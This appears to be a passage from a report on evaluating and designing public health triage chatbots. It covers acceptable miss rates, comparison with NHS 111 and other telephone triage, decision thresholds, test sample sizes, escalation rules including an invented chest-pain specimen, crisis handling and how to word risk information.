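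The researchers tried this on a chatbot that helps people in Utah stop smoking. The English version passed, with problematic responses in three of 100 on-topic answers and two of 50 off-topic ones. The experts accepted only 68 of 100 answers from the Spanish version, and often disagreed about which were problematic. The team had left some reference documents untranslated and used machine-translated questions.

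King describes the 5% limit and the number of questions as pragmatic starting points, not evidence-based figures, and says that clinical uses may need stricter criteria. The sample is also small. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, three problematic answers out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 7.6%. Five out of 100, which still passes, would also be compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

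The framework suits a chatbot for smokers better than one that gives triage advice. If 2% of users have emergencies, about two of every 100 typical questions will involve one. A chatbot could miss both and stay well under the 5% limit, so safety would depend on an expert noticing the misses and asking for the wider review.

### No worse than the existing service

Comparing a chatbot with the existing service avoids demanding accuracy that no human service achieves. But someone first has to measure the existing service, and the result depends on who does the triage and how researchers count errors.

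*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,946 calls to NHS 111, the urgent-care phone line, in north-west England. A call handler without clinical training assessed each patient using software, and a clinician, usually a nurse, then assessed the patient again. The researchers compared both assessments with hospital records for the next 24 hours.

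Among patients admitted to hospital, the handlers had rated 94.1% as needing care within six hours, and the clinicians had rated 81.5% that way. The handlers caught more of these patients because they were very cautious, rating 71% of all calls as needing care within two hours, compared with 20% for the clinicians. A chatbot that caught 88% would therefore do better than the clinicians but worse than the handlers, so a service could get the result it wanted by choosing which group to compare the chatbot with.

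Performance also varied within the same service. The odds of possible under-triage were more than five times as high at one of the three providers as at another, after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics. The differences between individual clinicians were even larger.

Hospital records are an imperfect reference standard, because some patients got worse after the call. Of the admitted patients clinicians had rated as less urgent, 63% left hospital within a day. The study also covers only calls that handlers passed to a clinician, so it leaves out people handlers told to look after themselves. Serious misses are especially likely to go unnoticed in that group. In an earlier study that Sexton and colleagues cite, 11% of the patients NHS 111 had advised to care for themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours.

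Studies in other countries used different methods. For *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a panel of 24 physicians listened to 1,294 recorded calls to Danish out-of-hours services. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a Dutch study from 2008, people posing as patients phoned 17 out-of-hours centres, and none of the centres detected them.

| Who judged the urgency | Under-triage | As a share of |
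|---|---|---|
| NHS 111 call handlers | 5.9% | Patients admitted within 24 hours |
| NHS 111 clinicians | 18.6% | Patients admitted within 24 hours |
| Danish nurses using software | 3.7% | All calls |
| Danish GPs | 7.3% | All calls |
| Dutch out-of-hours centres | 41% | Test calls of low or moderate urgency |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. In the NHS 111 study, emergency departments rated 3,003 patients as needing immediate or very urgent care, but phone clinicians had rated 493 of them as able to wait more than six hours. Those 493 were 16.4% of the very urgent patients but only 0.5% of all callers. A supplier's chatbot that under-triages 2% of all users may therefore be far worse than a nurse line that under-triages 4% of emergencies, because the chatbot's percentage also counts users who had no emergency.

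Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too inconsistent to set an acceptable error rate for symptom checkers. They still recommended that suppliers aim for the lower end of the error rates in telephone triage, which they put at about 10% under-triage. That target is based on measured performance, and nobody has shown that patients are safe enough at that level.

A "no worse" standard also needs a margin, because no test can prove that two error rates are identical. Suppose nurses and a chatbot both miss 10% of emergencies. Testers would need about 450 emergencies for each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot's miss rate is less than five percentage points higher. For a margin of two points, they would need about 2,800 each. Giving both the same cases can reduce these numbers, but a comparison still usually needs more cases than a check against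 a fixed limit.

The margin also allows losses in accuracy to add up if the service compares each new chatbot with the last one. Five replacements in a row could each be two points worse than the one before and still pass, leaving patients with a tool ten points worse than the original nurses. The service should therefore compare every new chatbot with those nurses.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

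Neither approach quantifies how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly, but decision analysis makes this explicit. Let p be the probability that a user has an emergency, C(under) the harm of not sending someone with an emergency to hospital, and C(over) the harm of sending someone without one.

- If the chatbot sends the user to emergency care, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(over).
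- If it does not, the expected harm is p × C(under).

Sending the user is better when p × C(under) is greater than (1 − p) × C(over). Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C(over) + C(under)) > C(over), so the rule is to send the user to emergency care if:

p > C(over) / (C(over) + C(under))

If missing an emergency is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the chatbot should send anyone with more than about a 2% (1 in 51) chance of an emergency to emergency care. If a miss is only four times worse, the threshold rises to 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* shows this for a missed cancer compared with an unnecessary invasive procedure.

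The formula also works in reverse, which helps when nobody can put a number on the harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A health service could similarly ask patients and clinicians how likely a heart attack would have to be before they would want to go to A&E.

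The same weights can be used to compare whole products. The table uses the million users from the first example and counts each needless referral as one unit of harm. The cautious chatbot still has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, while the selective one has 90% and 97%.

| Policy | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Harm if a miss counts 50 | Harm if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
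| Cautious chatbot | 1,000 | 98,000 | 148,000 | 198,000 |
| Selective chatbot | 2,000 | 29,400 | 129,400 | 229,400 |
| Send everyone | 0 | 980,000 | 980,000 | 980,000 |
| Send nobody | 20,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The selective chatbot misses twice as many emergencies as the cautious one but avoids 68,600 needless referrals. It does less harm overall if one missed emergency counts as much as 50 needless referrals, but more harm if it counts as much as 100. The two chatbots do equal harm at about 69. A fixed 5% limit on misses would have ruled out the selective chatbot without anyone discussing the referrals it avoids.

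Vickers and colleagues express this comparison as net benefit:

Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of users and t is the threshold probability. At 50 to 1, the net benefit is 0.0170 for the cautious chatbot and 0.0174 for the selective one, so the ranking is the same as in the table. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) advises comparing tools across a range of preferences rather than choosing one weight. If neither chatbot has the higher net benefit across the whole range people find reasonable, as here, the service has to argue about which weight to use.

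Under this approach, surprisingly low sensitivity can be acceptable. Fuller and colleagues found that, for anyone willing to accept 6 to 16 false alarms for each serious injury found, the best checklist identified just 37% of serious injuries. That may be defensible for patients already on their way to a hospital, but would be hard to defend for people at home.

The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which can't be right for a national service. The table shows that, at 50 to 1, sending all million users to emergency care would do slightly less harm than sending nobody. In reality, emergency departments would stop functioning, and people with real emergencies would die waiting. Each needless referral does more harm as departments fill up, so a service should estimate that harm at the volumes it expects. The harm of a missed emergency also varies, since "see a doctor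 tomorrow" is usually a less dangerous error than "stay at home".

The rule is hard to apply to language models in practice because it requires a believable value for p, and the chatbots in the psychiatric test were confident even when they missed emergencies. A model told to send anyone whose risk is above 2% may therefore not do so. The weights are more useful for choosing between tested products, or between more and less cautious versions of the same product.

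### How many emergencies a test needs

Whichever approach a service chooses, it needs a reliable estimate of the miss rate. If a chatbot misses 5% of emergencies, its chance of handling n different emergencies without a miss is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at 59 cases (0.95^59 = 4.8%). A test of 59 different emergencies without a miss therefore supports the claim "under 5% missed" at 95% confidence. The claim "under 1% missed" requires 299 cases without a miss, because 0.99^n first falls below 5% at n = 299.

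A single miss raises these numbers. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 4.8% chance of no misses in 59 cases, but a 20% chance of one at most. Testers need more cases to bring that chance back below 5%:

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed for "under 5% missed" | Emergencies needed for "under 1% missed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

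The tester has to choose a row before starting. If a supplier that sees one miss in 59 cases can add 34 more to reach 93, a chatbot that misses 5% of emergencies gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it again.

The smallest test also often fails good products. A chatbot that misses only 2% of emergencies has about a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss. With 208 cases and up to five misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 76%, so a supplier that trusts its product has a good reason to pay for the larger test.

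These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble the emergencies that users will have. Repeated runs of the same case are not independent. Suppose a chatbot always misses one type of emergency that makes up 10% of the total, and always recognises the rest. If testers draw six cases at random and run each ten times, there is a 53% chance that none of the six is the type it misses and it scores 60 out of 60. With 60 separate cases drawn at random, its chance of a perfect score would be about 0.2%.

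Testers should run each case several times to see how much the chatbot's answers vary. They should report the number of different cases, rather than the number of runs, as the sample size, and could count a case as missed if the chatbot fails it on any run.

Setting separate limits for different groups multiplies the number of test cases needed. Showing "under 5% missed" in each of five languages takes at least 295 emergency cases, and "under 1%" takes 1,495. Both totals are optimistic because they assume the chatbot misses none. A chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies in every language has less than a 1% chance of passing all five 59-case tests. Allowing five misses in 208 cases per language, or 1,040 cases in total, raises its chance to only about one in four.

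Testers can save clinicians' time by translating the same cases into each language, but the Spanish test in Utah suggests that native speakers should write the cases or at least rework the translations. Reporting one average across all languages could hide a failure as large as the one in Utah if most users spoke English.

Fuller and colleagues used similar arithmetic to plan their trauma study. They aimed for 570 seriously injured patients to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within two percentage points, and another 2,014 patients without serious injuries to measure a specificity of 70% with the same precision. For children, they allowed a margin of five points, so a result of 95% could have meant anything from 90% to 100%.

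Finding enough emergencies may be the hardest part. If 2% of real users have one, a service would need to test its chatbot on about 15,000 ordinary conversations to find 299 emergencies. It can reach that number faster by adding cases written for the test or past emergency records, as long as it reports those results separately from the results for ordinary conversations.

### Is a strict limit worth the delay?

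The argument for a lower bar is based on what people do now. They ask commercial chatbots, search the web or wait in phone queues, and some give up. Nguyen and colleagues think symptom checkers are likely to be better than an unguided web search. A slightly less accurate answer straight away may also help more than a correct one after two hours on hold.

On this view, a strict limit on missed emergencies can lead to more deaths. Suppose 20,000 people with emergencies would use an official chatbot each year, and their present sources of advice miss 10% of those emergencies. A chatbot that misses 5% would reduce missed emergencies from 2,000 to 1,000 a year. Holding it back for a year to get the rate below 1% would mean 1,000 extra misses during that year.

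The argument for a higher bar is that an official tool changes what people do. If a government puts a chatbot at the entrance to its health service, some people will use it who would otherwise have called an ambulance straight away. Suppose 20,000 people with emergencies use a chatbot that misses 5% of emergencies, or 1,000. If half of them would otherwise have gone directly to emergency care, only the other 10,000 would have relied on sources that miss 10%, so the present system would also miss 1,000. If more than half would have gone directly, launching the chatbot increases the number of missed emergencies, even though its miss rate is half that of the other sources.

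The claim that a good official chatbot would work better than what people use now also needs evidence from real users, because the 2024 models in the Oxford experiment did not help people choose the right level of care.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what users would have done without the chatbot. A health service can measure this in a pilot by asking users what they plan to do before the conversation begins, then comparing the chatbot's advice with that plan. For people who meant to stay at home, even an imperfect tool can prevent harm by catching some emergencies. For people with an emergency who already meant to call an ambulance, the chatbot's triage advice can do little except delay them or talk them out of it, so the limit on misses should be much stricter for them.

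## Escalation rules: when to send a user to emergency care or a human

A chatbot can recognise an emergency and still fail the patient. It might put the advice to call an ambulance below six paragraphs of explanation, or pass the case to a nurse whose shift has ended. A rule for escalation, whether to emergency services, a clinician or a crisis line, therefore needs five parts:

- **Trigger:** the words or answers that start the rule, such as "my chest feels tight".
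- **Check:** any question the chatbot asks before it acts.
- **Message:** what the chatbot tells the user to do.
- **Handover:** how the user reaches help, and how the service finds out whether they did.
- **Record:** what the service keeps, so that someone can later see why the rule did or didn't apply.

Each part can fail while the others work. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a small, older model often told users with red flags to act immediately but recommended self-care. It did this for a sudden severe headache and for a swollen face with throat discomfort. A tester who looked only for urgent wording would have passed many of these replies. The prompts told the model to answer as a layperson would, which may explain some of the failure.

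### How nurses and call handlers escalate

Emergency departments in many countries use the Manchester Triage System to decide which patients to see first. According to its 2005 manual, *Emergency Triage*, the nurse picks one of about 50 charts, such as chest pain or headache, instead of trying to make a diagnosis. The nurse then looks for the signs on that chart, starting with the most dangerous. The most urgent sign present sets the patient's priority on a five-level scale, from immediate care to a wait of up to four hours.

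Patients with none of the higher signs usually get the fourth level by default, not the lowest. Many charts have a "risk limit", which is the lowest priority a nurse may give before all the necessary observations are complete. Patients with missing information are therefore kept out of the lowest priority, but not every unclear case is treated as an emergency.

The record can be three lines long, giving the chart, the deciding sign and the result, so an auditor can check it in seconds. The manual's example is "Chest pain", "Pleuritic pain" (pain linked to breathing) and "Urgent".

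NHS Pathways, the question software behind England's NHS 111 line, applies the same order to phone calls. Its *How it works* page says call handlers first ask about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. They also act quickly when callers name a condition such as a heart attack or stroke, because they are often right. If the answers are serious enough, the software sends an ambulance and the questions stop. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Recommended systematic approach to triage* (2024) likewise tells nurses to stop assessing as soon as they find an urgent need.

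The handler turns to the main symptom only after these first questions. If the caller has no single main or worst symptom, the handler should ask a clinician. The software also has rules for uncertain answers. Since September 2025, women and girls aged 12 to 55 with abdominal pain who are "not sure" whether they are pregnant have been asked the same questions about fainting as those who say yes (NHS Pathways, 2025). The questions are meant to detect an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding.

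These systems make mistakes too. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* cites a study in which the Manchester system had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 78%. Marsden, Newton and colleagues (2016) adapted the Manchester method for the telephone in a book also called *Emergency Triage*. They call remote triage inherently riskier because the patient isn't present and many of the usual indicators are unavailable. A text chatbot has even less information, since it can't hear that someone is gasping.

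One advantage of free text is that users can mention several symptoms at once. NHS 111 online handles one symptom at a time, and the NHS tells users to choose the one that bothers them most. A woman with a swollen leg and slight breathlessness might choose the leg, although the two together can mean a blood clot has reached her lungs. A chatbot could catch the combination if she mentioned both.

### Three designs for a language-model chatbot

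Escalation rules can be fixed in software outside the language model. The simplest version searches each message for phrases such as "can't breathe" before the model replies. Clinicians can read every rule, and users can't override one by arguing with the chatbot. But people describe symptoms in more ways than anyone can list, so in newer versions a language model translates the message into standard symptoms, and fixed rules then determine whether to escalate.

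Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India over WhatsApp, built a tool of this kind for its nurses. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. The old version, in which a model judged each message using a list of danger signs, caught 56.5% of emergencies. The new one, with 231 rules written by clinicians, caught 81.0%. False alarms rose from about 44 messages to about 73, calculated from the published percentages.

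Most of the gain came from writing the rules down, not from moving them outside the model. When the researchers put the same rules in the model's instructions and let it decide, it caught 83.7%, and the difference from using separate rules could be due to chance. But separate rules let staff find and repair faults. In one missed emergency, the model had correctly identified a pregnant woman's very high blood pressure, but the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk. Clinicians could widen that rule without changing the model.

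*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. In its system, GPT-5.2 answers the questions in telephone nurses' guidelines, and the most urgent question answered "yes" determines the advice. The system chose the right triage level in 95% of 566 cases, compared with 47% for the model alone, and over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. However, the guidelines' owner wrote each case to test a particular question in those guidelines. On the cases from Semigran's 2015 symptom-checker study, the system's accuracy was only 58%.

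Worryingly, that drop occurred because the system treats anything the notes don't mention as absent, and experts judged that many of the older cases needed a follow-up question. Treating missing information as a "no" is the opposite of how NHS Pathways handles an uncertain pregnancy. If a patient forgets to mention breathlessness, the system should ask about it rather than assume it is absent.

A model can interpret "like a belt tightening round my ribs" without a rule for it, but it may settle on an answer too early. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations between nurses and patients in stages. The opening complaint largely determined the models' urgency ratings, and deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Two of the models could list the red flags in those later exchanges when asked,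 but the red flags didn't change their ratings as they should have.

On 50 of the conversations, each model and three clinicians chose when to give a final rating. The best model scored 0.295 on a measure of agreement with the correct level, where 1 is perfect, and every clinician scored at least 0.887. The test used a five-level hospital scale, and the models favoured the second and third levels. A public chatbot might send patients at both levels to hospital, so the practical harm could be smaller than these scores suggest.

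A chatbot can run both the rules and the model and act on the more urgent result. Suppose the rules miss 20 of 100 emergencies and the model misses ten. Together they miss at most ten, and about two if their failures are unrelated. However, using both can raise more false alarms. If the rules wrongly flag 5% of users without an emergency and the model wrongly flags 8%, the combination wrongly flags between 8% and 13%.

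| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Same result every time; staff can inspect and repair them | Miss symptoms and combinations that nobody wrote down |
| Model's judgment | Understands unusual wording | May ignore late facts or withdraw good advice |
| Both, more urgent result wins | Misses only what both miss | More false alarms than either alone |

Combining fixed rules with a language model's judgement is the best choice for a public chatbot, but the case for it so far rests mostly on reasoning. Neither Jagga and colleagues nor Janiszewski and colleagues tested the combination. Fixed rules can also perform poorly. Heerschap and colleagues found that a structured tool was more consistent than a language model but under-triaged more patients. The two parts should be as independent as possible, because if one model both extracts the symptoms for the rules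 and judges the urgency, a single misreading can cause both to miss an emergency. A service should therefore also run a plain phrase search, and report how many emergencies each part missed and how many both missed.

### Hard cases for the test set

A chatbot can pass an emergency test by escalating everything, so each emergency in the test needs a harmless look-alike. These invented pairs cover six difficulties:

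| Difficulty | Should escalate | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that emerges late | Dizziness, then weakness on one side | Dizziness after a missed meal that soon passed |
| Playing symptoms down | "It's only tight when I breathe, I'm probably just stressed" | "Sorry, wrong button, I have no chest pain" |
| Ordinary-sounding symptoms | Stomach ache and faintness with a late period | The same cramps as every month |
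| Someone else's symptoms | Fever in a three-week-old baby | The same fever in a cheerful six-year-old |
| Self-harm or suicide | "I've been saving up my tablets" | "This homework is killing me" |
| Suspected abuse | "He grabbed me by the throat again" | A bruised shin from football |

The first pair adapts an example from Hua and colleagues. Testers should place the decisive symptom at several points in a conversation, including after the chatbot has given reassuring advice. When users play symptoms down, testers should distinguish an excuse from a real correction. "It's probably stress" adds no medical fact, so the chatbot should keep its advice, as the repaired Kenyan chatbot did in the WhatsApp tests. Testers should also vary how users frame the question, because *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* found that framing affects how safely models respond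 to red flags.

Some messages about emergencies contain no alarming words. One message to Noora Health said that nine months were complete and the operation date had passed. The tool missed it because its vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy.

When people write about someone else, the chatbot has to work out who the patient is. Noora Health's tool once raised a false alarm because a pregnant woman asked about swelling on her baby's lungs and the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother. The patient's age also matters, since a fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. NHS 111 online accepts only people aged five and over. A chatbot with a similar limit still has to ask the patient's age early and give the parent of a baby another way to get help.

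Reports of abuse need a different handover because the abuser may be reading the user's phone, and an automatic callback or text could put the user in more danger. The chatbot should first ask whether it is safe to continue and whether the person is hurt or in immediate danger, then offer the police, emergency care or a specialist service. If a child may be at risk, the message also has to reach staff who know the local child-protection procedure. Testers should check both what the chatbot recommends and what remains on the screen afterwards.

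### Suicide and self-harm

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked the committee about risks, safeguards, and evidence before and after launch. Members stressed that suicidal thoughts are hard to monitor, according to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025). The law firm AGG concluded in *Paranoid Android* that safeguards for escalating a crisis would be central to how the FDA evaluates these products.

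The discussion summarized in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) applies only indirectly to a government health chatbot, because the committee's chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. But someone who asks a government health chatbot about sleeping pills may be thinking of an overdose.

Recent research suggests that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to crisis resources (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). In *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, Voss (2026) reports that this failure occurred in 35% of test conversations in a study by the company Scale AI. The headline is misleading because the figure is a share of conversations, not chatbots. Voss adds that the failure was most pronounced in longer conversations, where models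 offered empathy instead of a referral. A test that scores warmth or recognition could therefore pass a reply that never gives a crisis number.

The trigger for emergency escalation must not depend on a stated plan to die. When the 15 chatbots tested by Weilnhammer and colleagues missed psychiatric emergencies, they often identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, citing the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence. A man who has stopped eating because he thinks his food is poisoned needs immediate help even if he has no wish to die.

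Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, recommend that a chatbot acknowledge the crisis without judgment, assess the risk, give suitable crisis resources and hand over to a person where one is available. They say consent screens should not delay this help, and they warn against locking users out without another source of support. One chatbot in the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* bypasses the language model when it detects suicidal thoughts and shows fixed text with crisis lines. If the detector works, this would prevent the inconsistency of ChatGPT Health's crisis banner. The fixed text should still lead to a person, because users who see the same message repeatedly may close the chat.

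A phone number alone may also be too little. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Users in her position have so far been unable to confide in another person, so a direct connection to a crisis worker requires less of them than advice to talk to someone.

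### When the chatbot is unsure

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group, proposes two measures for general health chatbots in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. The low-confidence trigger rate is how often the chatbot's confidence falls below a set threshold, so that it asks a clarifying question or redirects the user to a person. CHAI's target is below 5%. The escalation success rate measures how well those escalations work and should be above 90%.

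A low trigger rate is good only if the chatbot's confidence reflects its accuracy. The chatbots in the psychiatric test rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, so they would have met CHAI's first target while giving no warning of the emergencies they missed. Confidence ratings shouldn't trigger escalation unless testers have shown that the ratings are lower when the chatbot is wrong.

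A service can treat a case as uncertain when the user leaves a red-flag question unanswered, gives contradictory answers, or writes in a language the service hasn't tested. It can do the same when repeated runs of the same message give different levels of urgency. The chatbot should then ask the one question most likely to settle the matter and, if it still can't tell how urgent the case is, choose the more urgent option or involve a clinician. The design proposal *LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults* likewise puts a clinician's review ahead of conversational reassurance.

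The 90% target is too low for emergencies. If a chatbot identifies 19,000 of 20,000 users with emergencies but 10% of handovers fail, 1,900 of the people it identified don't reach help, almost twice as many as the 1,000 it missed. A service also must not count a handover as successful if the chatbot only shows a phone number or if the user leaves the queue before reaching anyone.

### Too many escalations and too few staff

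A rule that sends everyone to hospital misses no emergencies, but it could crowd emergency departments, and Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowding to delays and worse outcomes. Users may also start to ignore the warning if false alarms are frequent.

Staff corrections are a poor measure of how many alerts are false. Noora Health's nurses marked 17.8% of live alerts as unnecessary, but about 38% of alerts were wrong in the test, where clinicians had labelled every message. The gap may partly reflect different messages in the live service and rules that clinicians have added since the test. But the researchers say busy nurses can make mistakes when correcting the tool, so the live figure may be too low.

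Escalating users to a nurse instead of a hospital shifts demand from hospitals to nurses. If a chatbot passes 5% of a million conversations a year to nurses, they get about 137 a day. At ten minutes each, those cases take about 23 hours of nurses' time a day, and they won't arrive evenly. NHS 111 online puts its users in the same callback queue as people who phoned, so unnecessary escalations there would delay those callers too.

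In an emergency, the chatbot should give the emergency number at once, whether or not a nurse is free. For less urgent cases, it should say how long the wait is and set a deadline based on how long the patient can safely wait. If nobody has answered by then, it should direct the user to the next service that is open. It also has to keep reading messages while the user waits, since the patient may get worse. One of the services in the WhatsApp tests failed to do this.

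### A specimen rule for chest pain

This invented rule is for adults in Britain. Clinicians would have to approve the symptoms and time limits before anyone used it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any message mentions current or recent pain, tightness, pressure or burning in someone's chest, or a possible heart attack. A phrase search and the model both look for this, and either can start the rule. |
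| Check | If the user has named a heart attack or a danger sign, skip this step. Otherwise ask one question: has it lasted more than 15 minutes, or is there breathlessness, sweating, sickness, faintness, or pain in the arm, jaw, neck or back? Treat "yes", "not sure" and two minutes of silence as an emergency. After "no", continue the questions but recommend nothing less than a same-day assessment. |
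| Message | "Call 999 now. This could be a heart attack." A call button follows, with no other advice above it. |
| Handover | Ask whether the user is through to 999. After "no" or two minutes of silence, repeat the message and alert a staffed desk, which phones the user if it has a number. If the desk is closed, keep the call button on screen and tell the user to get help from someone nearby. Only a clinician can lower the advice. |
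| Record | Chart, deciding sign and advice, with the user's words, the times, the versions of the rules and model, and who took over. |

Suppose a man types that he has had indigestion and a tight chest since breakfast. When the chatbot asks a follow-up question, he says he is a bit sweaty but the heating is on. The chatbot tells him to call 999, and repeats the advice when he says he would rather wait an hour. He presses the call button, and two minutes later his call appears in the ambulance service's log. The record begins "Chest pain; sweating; call 999". The log entry is needed to confirm the handover because he could have pressed the button and hung up before anyone answered.

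Before launch, the rule should pass these tests:

1. **Recognition:** no miss on any run of 299 different descriptions of emergency chest pain, the minimum for a claim of "under 1% missed".
2. **Late signs:** the decisive symptom appears in the second, fifth and tenth message, including in conversations that began with another subject.
3. **Pressure:** users make excuses, ask for self-care advice or insist on waiting, and the advice to call 999 stays the same.
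4. **Missing answers:** users reply "not sure", answer only half the question, misspell the symptoms or stop typing.
5. **Other people:** a daughter writes for a father with dementia, and a parent writes about a child, whom this adult rule must pass to another route.
6. **Look-alikes:** users ask how heart attacks happen, or describe an old injury that has healed. The service reports how many of them the chatbot sends to 999 and how many to a same-day appointment.
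7. **Breakdowns:** testers switch off the model, then the phrase search, then the connection to the staffed desk. The 999 message must still appear each time.
8. **Live handovers:** actors complete the whole process by day, at night and on a public holiday, with the ambulance service's agreement. Testers measure how many reach a person and how long it takes.
9. **Records:** a clinician who took no part in the tests reads a sample and can tell from each record why the chatbot escalated or didn't.

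## Wording advice so that people understand and follow it

A chatbot can choose the right level of care and still word its advice so badly that the patient doesn't get that care. "Seek medical attention if symptoms persist or worsen" doesn't specify whom a man with stomach pain should contact, how long he should wait or what would count as worse. In the Oxford experiment, people could barely tell the good suggestions in a chatbot's replies from the bad ones. A health service should therefore test before launch whether people understand the advice, as well as whether it is correct. Medicine makers already run such tests on leaflets and labels, and researchers have spent decades comparing ways to describe risk.

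### Percentages, frequencies and relative risk

The largest recent review is Making Numbers Meaningful, a US project on how the public understands health numbers. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) summarize 1,119 of its findings on probabilities, drawn from 316 papers, and conclude that no single format is best for every purpose.

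Natural frequencies help most when several probabilities have to be combined. They follow one group of people through each step, as in the earlier example of a million chatbot users, where 19,000 of the 117,000 people sent to emergency care had an emergency. Most people can't work out that share from the percentages alone. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a Cochrane review of 35 studies, found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages by 0.69 standard deviations. At that difference, the average reader of frequencies would do better than about three-quarters of those who read percentages. The evidence comes from diagnostic and screening tests.

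This advantage does not extend to a single risk. Readers find "5 in 100" and "5%" equally likely and equally worrying, according to Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. The experiments in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* had slightly different results, with percentages giving the most consistent impression of the risk but also making it seem smallest. In both sources, the "1 in 20" format makes the same risk seem larger. It also makes risks harder to compare, because a bigger second number means a smaller risk.

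Relative risk figures affect decisions more than absolute ones. GPs in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a heart drug. When told that the drug would halve her risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, 68% would take it, compared with 18% when told that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions mean a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. Cochrane found that relative figures were more persuasive than absolute ones but no better understood. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on people's intention to act in 14 of 17 findings.

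A chatbot that tells a woman her pill "doubles the risk of a clot" may frighten her without telling her how likely a clot is. It should give the risk with and without the pill, for the same number of people over the same period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for makers of patient decision aids, adds that the message should say which group the risk applies to, because "The chance is 10%" could mean 10% of all women or 10% of women with her medical history.

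The FDA's *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011) is an evidence-based guide by current and former advisers to the agency, and its conclusions are not necessarily the FDA's. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues noted in *Words or numbers?* (2014) that the guide left out many of the studies they had found, so a health service should give more weight to the later reviews.

### What readers think "rare" means

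Writers often describe probabilities in words instead of numbers because they expect patients to find words easier. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies in English, many of which asked laypeople to turn such words into percentages. The table compares their answers with the European Commission's definitions of these words for side effects in medicine leaflets.

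| Word | Average estimate | Lowest and highest individual estimates | Official EU meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% and 80% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 0% and 90% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% and 85% | None |
| Common | 59% | 10% and 100% | 1% to 10% |
| Very common | 60% | 5% and 100% | 10% or more |

The average reader took "rare" to mean a risk at least 100 times higher than the official one, and saw almost no difference between "common" and "very common".

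Randomised trials confirm that describing risk in words leads people to overestimate it. Büchter and colleagues found ten trials in which people read the same leaflet with the risk given in either words or numbers. Those who read "common" put the risk about 35 percentage points higher on average than those who saw a number. Even among those who saw a number, at most half could give the correct risk afterwards. Almost all the participants were imagining that they needed the medicine, and they answered straight after reading.

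Putting a word beside the number is a risky compromise because it can raise people's estimates of side effects. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 339 people in which it did so for every side effect, four of them significantly. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that words with numbers still gave more accurate estimates than words alone. In that experiment, people judged personalised risks less accurately than general ones when they saw only words, but not when they also saw numbers. This matters for chatbots because they personalise almost everything they write.

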